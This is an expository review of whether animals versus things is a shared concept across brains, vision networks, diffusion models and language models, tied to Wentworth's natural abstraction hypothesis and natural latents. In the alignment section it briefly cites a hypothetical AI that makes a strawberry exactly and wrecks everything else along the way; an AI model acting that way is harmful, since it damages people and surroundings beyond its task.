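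In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) added noise to photographs from the THINGS collection and recorded the U-Net's activity as it removed the noise without a prompt. For sets of three objects, they checked whether the object whose activity was least similar to that of the other two was also the one people had picked as the odd one out. They made the same comparison using only the text encoder's representations of the objects' names.

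| Model | Agreement with people, best U-Net layer | Agreement with people, names only |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.3% | 44.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43.3% | 48.5% |
| Stable Diffusion Turbo | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| chance | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| highest possible, given disagreement between people | 67.2% | 67.2% |

In two of the three models, the names alone matched human choices better than any layer of the U-Net did. The U-Net scored about as high as self-supervised networks trained on the far smaller ImageNet. All three models had trained on captioned pictures, so these scores do not show what a generator learns without language. The test also covers similarities of every kind, so a network could score 45% whether its animacy division was strong or weak.

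### Generators without text

A generator trained without captions would provide better evidence. No published study seems to have shown such a generator a balanced set of animals and things and then clustered its internal responses or compared them with a brain's. Braunstein and colleagues suggest studying generators without language next, along with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. They say this would require a dataset of images with rated attributes, which does not yet exist.

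The closest result is from *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026), which studied a model that generates images like those in CIFAR-10. When the model chooses between animals and vehicles, the noise is still roughly double what it is when the model chooses a particular animal. Noise falls during generation, so the broad choice comes first. This is the order in which a trained model settles the content of an image, which is different from the order in which a network learns distinctions.

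CIFAR-10 has no captions, but its ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, almost the same as in STL-10. Animals against vehicles is therefore the obvious broad division in the training pictures. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) explains why that matters: whatever varies more in the training data tends to emerge earlier in generation. In the simplest version of the theory, the training pictures form a single bell-shaped cloud. Along a direction in which they have variance λ, the best estimate of the clean picture keeps a share

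λ / (λ + σ²)

of what the noisy picture shows, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When σ is 2, this share is 50% for a direction with a variance of 4 and only 20% for one with a variance of 1. The second direction reaches 50% when σ has fallen to 1. Real classes form separate clumps, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how a broad division can come first merely because it has more variance. As in STL-10, some of that variance may come from the backgrounds.

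*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) used a generator trained on ImageNet without class labels. The experimenters added noise to a picture and had the model remove it. With a little noise, only local details changed, but beyond a certain amount, the picture abruptly came back as a different kind of object. The experimenters detected these changes with a separate image classifier, so the results describe the pictures, not the generator's internal representation. The results also don't show whether, as noise increases, a dog turns into another animal before it turns into an inanimate object.

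*A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied six image generators that receive a class label instead of text. It compared the vectors they use to represent the ImageNet classes and found nearly the same similarity between every pair. A strong animacy division would have made classes on the same side of it more similar than classes on opposite sides. But each vector is the sum of a part for the class and a part for the current step of generation. At any one step, the second part is the same for every class and makes the vectors more alike, so a smaller division could remain after subtracting their average. These vectors are also only an input to the network, so they do not show how it represents a picture.

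### How text marks animacy

A language model learns the division from text, because people write about animals and things differently. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) point out in *When Language Models Fall in Love* that normally only animate beings can walk or think. English speakers also tend to mention animate beings first, even when that requires a less common construction such as the passive. Some other languages mark animacy explicitly in their grammar. A model that predicts the next word can use all these regularities. Hanna and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Jeffrey Elman trained a small network on an artificial language, and the network's representations of animate and inanimate nouns formed separate clusters.

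However, animacy is not necessarily the first division across a whole vocabulary. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analysed which distinctions matter most when a model learns to predict words in simple children's stories. The two strongest dimensions together picked out verbs and the third separated past from present tense, so grammatical distinctions ranked above any division among the things the words refer to.

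Animacy could still be the first division among nouns. Nava and Wyart predicted that broad splits would come before fine ones, and they found this order in both word vectors and large language models. But their tree contains only organisms, so their results can't show whether animals separate from artefacts first.

### Odd-one-out judgements

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the main dimensions behind models' judgements of objects. They gave the models the same 4.7 million sets of three THINGS objects that people had judged. GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short description, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. Both models are several generations old.

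The researchers then gave every object a list of weights, none of them negative, and adjusted the weights to predict the choices. If **x**ᵢ, **x**ⱼ and **x**ₖ are the lists for three objects, the predicted probability that *k* is the odd one out is

exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) / [exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) + exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ₖ) + exp(**x**ⱼ·**x**ₖ)].

The dot product **x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ is large when objects *i* and *j* have high weights on the same dimensions. A penalty kept most weights near zero, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 from the human judgements. They ordered the dimensions by total weight across all objects and named each one by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

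| Rank | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | household items, furnishings | multiple or repetitive things | metallic or artificial things |
| 2 | wild animals | animals | food |
| 3 | modern life | food | animals |
| 4 | support frames | plants, green things | textiles |
| 5 | electronics, technology | grand or spectacular things | plants |

A dimension for animals ranks second in both models and third in people. GPT-3.5 also has dimensions for livestock (26th), insects (29th), sea creatures (35th) and birds (44th), so animals account for more of its weight than the second-place dimension alone.

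These ranks do not show where animacy would fall in a cluster tree or a principal component analysis. A dimension with the same weight for every object could have the highest total without distinguishing any objects. Because no weight is negative, a dimension can mark the presence of a property but cannot have animals at one end and inanimate objects at the other. The inanimate objects are spread over many dimensions, such as those for tools, vehicles and clothing. Du and colleagues report that maps of the objects support the distinction between animate and inanimate, but they did not test whether it was the broadest distinction.

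Many of the models' dimensions resembled human ones. Of each model's 66 dimensions, 31 in GPT-3.5 and 42 in Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. People relied more on colour and shape than the models did, and only people had dimensions for red, white and black. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found a similar gap for visual properties in representations taken from language models.

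The descriptions given to GPT-3.5 may have helped it with animals, because they came from definitions in WordNet, Google and Wikipedia, and a definition of a dog or a beetle usually includes the kind of animal it is. The model's answers also may not match its internal representations. Du and colleagues could compare the two only in smaller, open models, where similarities based on answers correlated with those based on internal activity at 0.55 for a language model and 0.38 for a model that also accepts images.

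Du and colleagues compared the dimensions with fMRI data from four people who had seen photographs of natural scenes. GPT-3.5's dimensions matched the similarities between brain responses about 60% as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. The match was closest in brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. But neither model had judged these photographs. The researchers estimated each photograph's position on the 66 dimensions from CLIP's features of pictures and text, so some of the agreement may come from CLIP. The scores also combine all 66 dimensions, so they do not measure animacy alone.

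### Peanuts in love

Sentences provide a different test, because a writer can make any object behave like a person. Hanna and colleagues first gave ten language models pairs of sentences such as "Lisa was kissed by the boys" and "Lisa was kissed by the blouses". The models gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability in about 80% of passive pairs, compared with 86% for people, and some models did better than people with active sentences. A model could pass this test just by associating "kissed" with words like "boys".

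Hanna and colleagues therefore turned to stories in which an object acts as if it were alive. In one, a nurse talks to either a sailor or an oar about a boating accident. When people listen to the story, the first mention of the oar evokes a strong response in an EEG signal that grows when a word does not fit, but by the third mention the response is no larger than for the sailor. The researchers measured a model's surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the word. In all the models, surprise was higher for the oar than for the sailor at first and the difference was much smaller later, although only the largest matched the human result by the third mention.

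Repetition could explain that drop, because language models readily copy earlier words. In another set of 60 stories, an object acts like a person, and near the end a new adjective describes it. For example, a diamond that likes to eat erasers and sing is either "foolish" or "valuable". Over 90% of the time, the large models gave a higher probability to the adjective that suits a person than to the one that suits the object. Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024), in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, repeated several of these experiments with GPT-4 and other chatbots and got broadly similar results. They asked the chatbots to rate their own surprise from 0 to 30, which is less direct than measuring probabilities.

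A long story contains many hints that an object is animate, so Hanna and colleagues also wrote 10,000 short openings with only one hint, such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared each model's predictions for the next word with its predictions after "The chair began to" and after the same words with a person as the subject. The single verb moved the predictions towards those for a person, but not always far. After a kilt commented, the models predicted "walk" or "laugh", but after a telephone sighed, they predicted "ring". Whether language models treat a thing as animate therefore depends on what it does in the sentence as well as what kind of thing it is.

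### Animacy circuits

These experiments measured only the models' predictions. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal connections responsible for such predictions. They used pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in the verb, such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The expected next noun is a person in the first and an inanimate cause in the second. For each sentence, they calculated *m*, the model's average score for about 450 animate nouns minus its average score for about 450 inanimate ones.

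The researchers then ran the "blinded" sentence while replacing the activity in some of the model's connections with activity from the "examined" sentence. A circuit is a set of connections for which this replacement is enough to restore most of the preference for a person. Its faithfulness is

(*m*_patched − *m*_blinded) / (*m*_examined − *m*_blinded).

If *m* is 2 for "examined", −1 for "blinded" and 1.55 after the replacement, the faithfulness is 0.85. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so the researchers used gradients to estimate each connection's effect, ranked the connections by that estimate, and kept the fewest top-ranked connections that together reached a faithfulness of 0.85.

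They found such a circuit in all four models they tested. It needed 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, more than the circuits other researchers have found for simpler tasks. Random groups of connections of the same size restored almost nothing. Disabling the top 20 connections lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, and disabling other groups of 20 did no comparable damage.

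Much of the relevant information came from the verb. In the earliest layer, verbs that call for a person were already represented differently from verbs that call for an inanimate cause. Later layers turned that difference into a preference for animate or inanimate nouns.

Punzo and colleagues tested whether the circuits handle animacy in general by changing the sentences, the nouns to choose between, or both. The table shows how often each circuit still produced the right preference.

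| Model | New sentences | Names instead of common nouns | Both changed | Both changed, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

When both changed, the whole models still did well but the circuits mostly failed, so other parts of the models must also contribute. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a robust circuit for one animacy task, not a general mechanism for animacy. They kept only the sentence pairs that a model got right, which were 45% to 50% of the total, compared with 25% expected by chance.

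All the animate nouns in the main experiment named people, such as "officer" and "farmer". The inanimate nouns included events, states and substances as well as objects. The circuits therefore separate people who act from things that merely cause an effect, and the experiment does not show how they would classify animals such as dogs.

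## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims, and whether animacy fits it

Brains, vision networks and language models all distinguish animals from things in some form, though they differ on cases such as cow-shaped mugs. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different learners share concepts because the structure of the world favours them. John Wentworth developed the hypothesis as part of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the debate has taken place in online posts, and the *Natural Abstraction* page on the forum LessWrong lists dozens of them.

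### Three claims

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

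"Far away" can mean distant in space or in time. A gear consists of a vast number of jiggling atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Noise wipes out the other details before they reach distant parts. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse has to track the cat's position and direction, but not each hair, because a hair's movement has no predictable effect on the mouse.

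Wentworth calls the hypothesis "mainly an empirical claim". To test it, he proposed simulating a realistic system in detail and calculating what information reaches its distant parts. Researchers would check whether that information is low-dimensional and whether people recognise it as a concept. They could then train different learners on the same system and look for the same summaries inside them. In an early simulation of randomly connected variables, Wentworth found that two distant regions of 110 variables shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information. This supports abstractability in a toy system, but it cannot test human-compatibility because people have no everyday concepts for random networks.

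The hypothesis comes in stronger and weaker forms. In Wentworth's 2021 definition, the summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use, whereas the slides in Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* claim only that most human concepts are such summaries. If animacy is not a natural abstraction, that would count against the stronger form but hardly against the weaker one.

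Chan and colleagues separate two ideas that are often both called the natural abstraction hypothesis. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions can be described mathematically as information repeated in many parts of a system. Either hypothesis could hold for animacy without the other.

Universality also does not require every mind to have every concept. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would learn it from a few examples. In the version Chan and colleagues describe, different minds learn different subsets of one set of abstractions, and any sufficiently general mind could learn the rest. So a network without an animacy division would not refute the hypothesis if its training gave it no use for one.

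### One set of concepts or several

How much the hypothesis predicts depends on the size of that set. In a comment on Wentworth's post, John Maxwell distinguished a "unique" abstraction hypothesis, that there is one natural way to divide up a subject, from a "useful" one, that there is a limited number of good ways. He rejected the unique version because cultures and academic fields divide the same subject differently. If only the useful version is true, one learner may sort objects into animals and things while another sorts them into natural and artificial, and both divisions may be good.

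Wentworth's position lies between the two. He accepts that a learner's needs and values affect which abstractions it uses, but expects the available abstractions to be roughly discrete. A mind may have or lack the concept of a tree, but there should be no continuous range of concepts each slightly different from "tree". Chan and colleagues illustrate the claim with a gear's speed and temperature. A learner could in principle track any weighted sum of the two, but the hypothesis predicts that learners will track speed, temperature or both.

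Another disagreement is about how much a learner's starting assumptions, or prior, affect the concepts it learns. Callum McDougall, who surveyed the hypothesis in 2021, argued that it predicts human-like concepts only in AI systems whose priors resemble ours. Wentworth replied that data should outweigh the prior for an extremely wide range of priors.

For example, suppose a learner initially considers one hypothesis a million times less probable than its rival, but each observation is twice as likely if the first hypothesis is true as if the rival is. After 20 independent observations, the two are about equally probable, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. After 30, the first is about a thousand times more probable.

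This works only if the observations favour one hypothesis over the other. In ordinary photographs, nearly everything that looks like an animal is an animal, so a million photographs may contain almost no evidence about which of the two properties to use. The learner's prior, or the labels it receives, can then determine how it classifies a cow-shaped mug. Visual cortex and networks trained on ImageNet do classify such mugs differently, so two systems can agree on typical animals but disagree about where the concept's boundary lies.

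### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give an exact definition of a concept that different minds should be able to translate. A latent is a quantity, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain observations. For a system with parts *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

Mediation means that the parts are independent once we know the latent:

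*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × … × *P*(*X*ₙ | Λ).

The latent then accounts for all the information the parts carry about one another. For example, early rolls of a die with an unknown bias help to predict later ones, but only because they provide evidence about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the later rolls from the early ones.

Redundancy means that each part is enough to work out the latent:

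*H*(Λ | *X*ᵢ) = 0 for every part *i*,

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) In a picture of a bicycle, the colour of the frame is redundant across small patches of the frame. A weaker version of the condition requires only that we can recover the latent when any one part is missing. With two parts the versions are identical, because leaving out one part leaves only the other.

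The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. Each large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and once we know it, we can't learn anything more about the molecules in one chunk from the positions and speeds of those in a distant chunk.

An exact natural latent between two parts exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either part alone and the parts are independent once we know its value. Many systems have no natural latent. Three flips of a coin with an unknown bias are independent given the bias, but the bias can't be calculated from any single flip. If the parts are two batches of 1,000 flips, we can estimate the bias to within a few percentage points from either batch, so the bias is approximately natural. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow small errors in both conditions.

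#### What the theorems promise

The central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Suppose there are two parts. Everything they have in common has to pass through the mediating latent. The redundant latent is something they have in common, since we can calculate it from either of them, so the mediating latent must contain it. With small errors, standard information theory gives a bound for two parts:

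*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) + *H*(Λ′ | *X*₁) + *H*(Λ′ | *X*₂).

Here Λ is the mediating latent, Λ′ is the redundant one, and *I* is the information that the parts still share once we know Λ. If all three errors on the right are small, knowing Λ leaves little uncertainty about Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the parts but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent satisfies mediation, and the agents agree on how to divide the system into parts. Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

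The "if" follows from the central theorem. For the "only if", Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once Bob knows *X*₁, he can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. Bob must therefore be able to calculate Alice's latent from *X*₁ alone and, by the same argument, from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names.

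This guarantee applies only to agents that already make the same predictions. The theorem does not show that a brain and a neural network will come to make the same predictions, or that either will use a natural latent when one exists.

### Birds, cats and cups

We can test animacy against these conditions with an invented example, which is ours rather than Wentworth and Lorell's, as are the conclusions from it. In a small world, a quarter of the objects are birds, a quarter are cats and half are cups. An observer can see two parts of each object, its surface and what sticks out from it. Birds have feathers and wings, cats have fur and paws, and cups have glaze and a handle.

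Redundancy holds for animacy, because feathers or fur alone are enough to identify an animal, as are wings or paws alone. In the real world it would hold only roughly, since there are fur coats and feather pillows. If one in a hundred objects with fur or feathers were a coat or a pillow, seeing fur or feathers would leave an uncertainty of 0.08 bits about whether the object was an animal.

Mediation fails. Among the animals, half have feathers and half have wings. If the two features were independent, a quarter of the animals would have both. In fact half of them do:

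| Animals only | Wings | Paws |
|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 1/2 (1/4 if independent) | 0 (1/4 if independent) |
| Fur | 0 (1/4 if independent) | 1/2 (1/4 if independent) |

An observer who knows only that an object is an animal gives it a 50% chance of having wings. Seeing feathers raises this to 100%, so "animate" omits one bit of the information that the surface provides about each animal's limbs. This is far more than the 0.08 bits lost because of the coats and pillows.

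The finer kinds pass both tests. If the observer knows that the object is a bird, seeing feathers adds no information about the other part. Either part is also enough to identify the kind. The next table compares several possible latents by how much information the two parts still share, on average over all objects, once the observer knows the latent.

| Latent | Information still shared | Mediation | Redundancy |
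|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 bits | fails | holds |
| animal or thing | 0.5 bits | fails | holds |
| bird or not | 0.69 bits | fails | holds |
| cat or not | 0.69 bits | fails | holds |
| bird, cat or cup | 0 bits | holds | holds |
| each individual object | 0 bits | holds | fails |

Animacy accounts for 1 of the 1.5 bits, more than any other division into two classes. But this is because half the objects are animals. If half were birds and a quarter each were cats and cups, "bird or not" would account for 1 bit and "animal or thing" for 0.81. The mix of objects likewise affects how much variance animacy explains. Animacy also accounts for a smaller fraction of the bits when there are more kinds. With 16 kinds of animal and 16 kinds of thing, all equally common and equally easy to identify, the parts would share 5 bits, and animacy would account for 1 of them.

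The central theorem still guarantees that any latent satisfying mediation determines "animate", because "animate" is redundant. An agent with the concepts of bird, cat and cup can therefore always work out whether an object is an animal. But it can also work out whether the object belongs to the odd class of cats and cups. There are 2³¹ − 1, or about two billion, ways to divide 32 kinds into two classes. The theorem applies equally to all of them, so it does not single out the division between animals and things.

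### Animacy at a coarser grain

"Bird" satisfies mediation only because the example ignores differences between birds. Ducks have webbed feet and flat bills, and eagles have neither, so an observer who knew an object was a bird could still learn about its bill from its feet. Any category that contains distinct kinds fails mediation for the features that distinguish them. By this standard, "tree" would fail as badly as "animal", and human-compatibility would be false for a large share of everyday nouns. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the example used the wrong features for such a broad concept.

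Suppose the parts are instead whether an object moves by itself and whether it responds to others, for example by turning or fleeing when something approaches. In each encounter, a bird or a cat has a 90% chance of moving and, independently, an 80% chance of responding. Cups do neither. Given "animate", both happen in 72% of encounters, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.8, and learning that the animal is a bird doesn't change these probabilities, so mediation now holds.

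Redundancy holds approximately. In this idealized case, anything that moves is an animal, and if half the objects are animals, an object that stays still has a 9% chance of being one. That chance falls to about 0.1% if the object stays still in three independent encounters. In real encounters, moving and responding would be linked, because a sleeping cat does neither, although watching for a whole day would remove most of that link. Motion alone would also misclassify cars, which move, and corals, which hardly do.

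For these properties, animacy is close to a natural latent, because birds and cats do not differ on them. It would fail again if the observer also recorded how the animal moved, since birds fly and cats don't. An animal that lives among predators and prey has good reason to track the coarser properties, but a network trained on still photographs never observes either of them. In photographs, eyes and mouths might take their place, since birds and cats have them and cups don't. The latent would then be hard to distinguish from having a face, and the same difficulty arises when interpreting the response of visual cortex.

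*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves that if a latent stays natural as the proportions of a mixture change, it is also natural within each component. This helps to identify which latents can remain at a coarser grain. A comment on the proof gives the example of a collection of red cars and red apples. A latent that works for any proportion of the two cannot depend on features specific to either, so it captures only what they share, which is redness. In a mixture of birds and cats, such a latent could likewise capture self-motion and response to others.

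The reverse does not hold. Among birds alone, every object has feathers and wings, so there is nothing left for "animate" to explain and mediation holds trivially. Mediation also holds trivially among cats alone, and fails only when the observer sees both birds and cats.

One contributor to the discussions of natural latents has suggested a hierarchy instead. For trees, the parts at the lower level would be individual firs or acacias, and the latent would be the general properties of firs or acacias. At the next level, these general properties would be the parts, and "tree" would be the latent that connects them. "Animal" could sit above "bird" and "cat" in the same way. This matches how people arrange the words, but adding a higher level does not guarantee that mediation holds there. Birds and bats both have wings, for instance, so some kinds of animal would still share more with each other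 than with the rest.

### Objections to the theory

Animacy fails the test with one set of parts and nearly passes with another. Chan and colleagues make the general objection that the result depends on how we divide a system into parts. Their example is a pair of particles that are always on the same side of a point. If the parts are the two positions, each one reveals which side both particles are on. If we instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, that redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions, and Chan and colleagues see no general rule for choosing between them.

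Wentworth replies that the universe has a preferred division because physical influences are local, so it makes little sense to combine the states of several distant places into one variable. Locality rules out many strange descriptions, but it doesn't settle whether to describe a cat by its fur and paws or by its movements and reactions, and whether animacy fits the hypothesis depends on that choice.

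Chan and colleagues also object that the theory measures how much information a latent contains but does not account for how a mind represents that information. They give the example of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. Wentworth agreed. The 2025 theorems do not remove the problem, because they show that one agent's latent determines another's, but not that anyone could compute the second from the first.

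Visual cortex can only change the format of the information it receives from the retina, so a theory about information alone cannot predict how far apart the response patterns for a cat and a cup will be in inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

Some critics objected to theorems that applied only in the limit of infinite distance or infinitely many variables. Chan and colleagues point out that a gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance would leave out the gear. In a review of Wentworth's work, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, raised a similar problem. He tried to apply one of the theorems to windows and found that it gave no useful result for any finite number of them. Wentworth accepted that the theory needed to handle finite cases. The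 theorems about natural latents do so, with errors that can be calculated, which largely resolves the objection.

Soares also worried that the approach might be circular, because it defines a window by what we can infer from other windows, and we need the concept of a window to know which objects are windows. Wentworth and Lorell answer by comparing concepts to clusters. A common clustering algorithm assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, recalculates the centres from the points assigned to them, and repeats. Each step depends on the other, but the process usually settles on one of a few solutions. A reader objected that someone still has to choose which features to compare. Wentworth and Lorell expect good concepts to be robust to this choice, since a dog's genome, fur and bark all pick out the same cluster. Animacy is less robust, because self-motion tends to pick out the broad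 class of animate things but fur and feathers tend to pick out finer kinds.

Soares remains doubtful because he expects a great many abstractions to qualify once the definition is loose enough to include windows, and he expects the ones a mind uses to depend on its architecture, training and goals. Charlie Steiner similarly suggested that there may be too many similar abstractions for the idea to be useful. The two billion divisions of 32 kinds lend this concern some support, although they satisfy only redundancy and the hypothesis requires more. Chan and colleagues noted that no theorem had yet shown that natural abstractions are discrete or that any broad class of learners would acquire them. They also worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. Wentworth agreed that several key claims lacked theoretical support, but said he aimed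 to find the right theory quickly, using small experiments along the way, before trying to prove it to others.

### AI alignment and the brain

AI alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because human goals concern things like trees, cars and other people, not the positions of atoms. An AI system meant to protect animals, for example, needs something close to the human concept of an animal. If the hypothesis is true, such concepts should form in many systems without special training, and researchers should be able to find them inside a network and refer to them precisely. If it is false, researchers may have to work harder to make AI systems use human concepts. Chan and colleagues, who are sceptical of much of the mathematics, agree that whether universality is true is crucial to how hard alignment will be.

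A shared concept would not by itself make a system safe. Wentworth has said that an AI system with a precise concept of a strawberry on a plate might produce exactly that and still wreck everything else in the process. He is also less confident that human values are natural abstractions than that the things people value are.

The hypothesis is about internal concepts, so two systems that give the same answers could still count against it if they reach those answers differently. McDougall therefore proposed neuroscience as a test in 2021. Researchers could record brain activity while a person thinks about a concept, record a network's activity for the same concept, and look for a correspondence. McDougall expected this to be hard because brains are much more difficult to record from than networks, and because single neurons may be the wrong level of comparison. Representational similarity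 analysis doesn't require matching neurons, but most animacy experiments have shown people pictures rather than asking them to think about concepts.

Comparisons between species offer another test. Chan and colleagues quote an overview by Jan Kirchner, which reports that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons tuned to the tilt of a line. Only some animals, however, have such neurons arranged in pinwheel patterns. Kirchner's examples suggest that species can share what their neurons detect while differing in how the brain lays those neurons out. Species can also differ in finer distinctions. Dogs and humans both respond more to animals than to things, but they differ in their responses to faces and to their own species.

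## Whether convergence on animacy supports the hypothesis

Monkeys, humans, dogs and many neural networks respond differently to animals and to things, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. To count this agreement as support for the hypothesis, we need five premises:

- Brains and networks share the same division.
- The agreement does not come from the measure or from the choice of pictures.
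- The systems arrived at the division independently.
- Structure in the world explains the agreement better than shared inputs do.
- What holds for animacy holds for other concepts.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The hypothesis could still be true if the argument fails, and other evidence might support it.

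### Typical animals and unusual objects

The divisions called animacy in brains and in neural networks match only for typical cases, such as ordinary photographs of dogs, birds, hammers and cars. They differ for objects that have only some of the properties of animals. Human visual cortex groups a cow-shaped mug with cows, while standard networks group it with mugs. The cortex groups fruit with inanimate things, but the self-supervised networks trained by Tangtartharakul and Storrs sent food to the same experts as animals. The division also differs in language models, where the circuits that Punzo and colleagues found separate people from events and substances.

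A defender can answer that the hypothesis predicts only roughly the same concepts, and that people also disagree about borderline members of everyday categories. That would explain scattered disagreements, but the disagreement about look-alikes is systematic. Nearly every network that Duyck and colleagues tested placed look-alikes closer to objects, unless its training had grouped them with animals.

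It is also uncertain whether the division comes first in networks, as it does in the cluster trees for monkey and human IT. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) compared vision models with people on odd-one-out judgements between broad categories, within a single category, and at the boundary of a category. The researchers then adjusted the models to fit human judgements, which reduced the mismatch for all three kinds, but most for broad categories. So before the adjustment, the models had a lot of room to improve on broad distinctions such as animacy. However, the study used people's judgements rather than responses in visual cortex, and Mur and colleagues found that the two differ.

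The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. Brains and networks both separate typical animals from typical artefacts, but the boundary differs between them.

### Different features with the same dissimilarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not reveal which features of the pictures produced the distances within each system.

Suppose one system responds only to eyes and another only to fur. An experimenter shows both systems ten pictures of animals and ten of things, and builds a dissimilarity matrix for each system by counting two pictures as dissimilar if only one of them has the feature that system responds to. If every animal has visible eyes and fur and no thing has either, the two matrices are identical and their correlation is 1. If one animal's eyes are hidden and one of the things is a doll with eyes but no fur, the features still coincide in 18 of the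 20 pictures, and the correlation is 0.62, higher than the 0.49 between monkey and human IT. If the same two systems are shown five pictures for each combination of eyes and fur, the correlation falls to −0.06.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call such a false match a "mimic effect" and show that it can be extreme. They trained networks to sort photographs from the set that supplied the 2008 study's 92 pictures into six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. They altered one pixel in every photograph, and the pixel's position indicated the category. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate objects were near the top of the picture and those for animate ones were near the bottom, on the left for humans and on the right for other animals.

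The networks learned to rely on the pixel, sorting the photographs almost perfectly when it was there and failing without it. Yet when the test pictures contained the pixel, the networks' dissimilarities matched human IT as closely as those of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The match was significantly worse when the pixel for each category was in a random place. The researchers got a similar result for monkey IT with five-by-five-pixel patches, placed so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the monkeys' responses.

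Those pixel positions reproduced several levels of categories, but a single division can also produce much of a match. The animate-inanimate score did so in the 2014 comparison of models.

Real photographs have no such pixel, and Dujmović and colleagues accept that their experiments do not show that confounds produced any published result. The simple image measures in the 2008 study also did not produce the category clusters. But eyes, fur, curved outlines and fine texture occur together in ordinary pictures of animals, so two systems could easily rely on different features.

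The remedy is to test both systems with pictures in which the features do not occur together. Cortex and standard networks no longer agreed when tested this way with the cow-shaped mugs. At least part of their agreement on ordinary pictures therefore arises because they rely on different features that usually occur together. Agreement between monkeys and humans has not been tested this way.

#### Low scores and partial scores

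RSA can also make the opposite error. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four neurons that respond to directions around a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron does not respond to directions 90 degrees or more from its own. If we test the neurons with their preferred directions, each direction activates one neuron, and the response patterns don't overlap. If all the preferred directions shift by 45 degrees, each test direction activates two neurons equally. Neighbouring test directions now activate one neuron in common, so their similarity rises from 0 to 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical. In both cases, the responses determine the direction perfectly.

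A poor match is therefore weak evidence that two systems do different things. The example depends on the symmetry of a circle, where all directions are equivalent, so it applies more naturally to properties such as viewing angle than to a division into two classes.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that as the similarity of two representations approaches 1, so does the probability that they function alike. But the scores for animacy are far lower. The best layer of AlexNet correlated with human IT at 0.24. Noise in the brain data explains much of the gap between that score and 1, but a noisy 0.24 still cannot give the same assurance that the two function alike.

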